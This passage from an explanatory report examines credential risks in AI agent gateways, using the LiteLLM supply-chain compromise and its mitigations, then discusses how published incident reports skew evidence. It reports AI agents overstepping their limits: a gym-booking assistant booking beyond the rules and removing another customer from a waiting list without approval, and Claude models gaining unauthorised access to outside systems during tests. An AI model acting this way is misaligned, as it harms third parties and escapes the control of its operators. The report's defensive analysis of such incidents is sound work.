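Keeping every key in a gateway protects the keys from a manipulated agent, but it also puts them all in one place. Suppose the shop's gateway holds keys for payments, order records, e-mail and three model providers. A thief who steals one agent's refund token can issue refunds, but one who controls the gateway gets all six keys, can read the customer data that passes through it and may be able to change the rules or the log.

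Attackers have repeatedly targeted users of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway that routes requests to AI models and manages agents' access to tools. In August 2026, Ofonagoro reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that malicious releases of the software might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. The attackers got in through a compromised security scanner, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*.

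A second compromise followed in October. In May, LiteLLM's staff had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. They noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key, as Martin (2026) explains in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Five months later, an attacker used the key to get into the tool and take a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

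On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system published a version containing an attacker's code, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (Socket, 2026) reports that the code stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys for AI providers. The compromised version was on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, for about two hours. The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, though one organisation can download a package many times.

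Credentials can be stolen without any agent misbehaving. A gateway could apply every refund rule correctly and still lose the payment key to malicious code in its own software. The provider's safeguards would also be little help, because a thief with the key can call the payment system without using the model.

Operators have several ways to limit the damage:

- **Fix the version.** The security company SlowMist advised users to stay on version 1.106.2, according to EconoTimes' *SlowMist Warns LiteLLM 1.107.0 May Expose Cloud and AI Credentials* (2026). The malicious version had also gone out under the label "latest", so systems that install whatever is newest could have picked it up automatically.
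- **Replace the credentials.** Removing the malicious package doesn't cancel the keys it has already copied. An operator has to revoke every key that the gateway could read, which is what LiteLLM failed to do with its own key in May.
- **Use short-lived credentials.** The attacker was trying out stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. Credentials that lasted 15 minutes would probably have expired by then, unless the malicious code was still running and could collect new ones.
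- **Divide the keys.** The shop could run a separate gateway for payments, so that a compromise of the one that handles model requests wouldn't expose the refund token.

Fixing the version also leaves its security flaws unpatched. A week before the malicious release, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported other flaws in LiteLLM and relayed advice to patch immediately. But an operator who always updated at once risked installing the malicious version. Waiting a day before installing routine releases would have avoided the October package. An operator might reasonably risk installing an urgent fix sooner, after checking that the developers had announced that version.

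If someone stole the payment token, they could ignore a refund limit that only the gateway applies, but a daily limit in the payment system would still hold.

### What published cases leave out

Companies rarely publish accounts of deletions that their gateways blocked. Case reports are therefore much better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often they work. The public record might look the same even if 999 other companies had given an agent a token like PocketOS's and lost nothing.

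Small harms also tend to go unreported. One exception, described in a notice from Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), involved an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and couldn't undo the change. The case became public because ABC News reported it. Most people who lose a place in a gym class would never find out that an agent was responsible.

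An incident rate can change greatly depending on which runs are counted, even when runs without incidents are included. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. It later found the fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed.

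Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no further incidents as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower than the earlier figure. This lower rate is misleading as a measure of risk because it includes agents without internet access, which could not have broken into an outside system. The shop cannot use either rate to estimate how often a support agent will misuse its payment token. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may reflect one faulty set-up more than four separate failures.

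The people who write these accounts often have something at stake. Crane had angry customers and two suppliers to blame, Meta had reason to stress that the data stayed inside the company, and OpenAI investigated its own agent. AISI was also reporting on its own mistakes, but its account is easier to assess because it gave the number of runs and described its errors in setting up the exercise.

The missing controls are more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. It is easy now to recommend a token that can only manage domains, but before April PocketOS hadn't realised how much its token could do. To catch the problem in advance, someone would have had to check every credential the agent might find, including that token.
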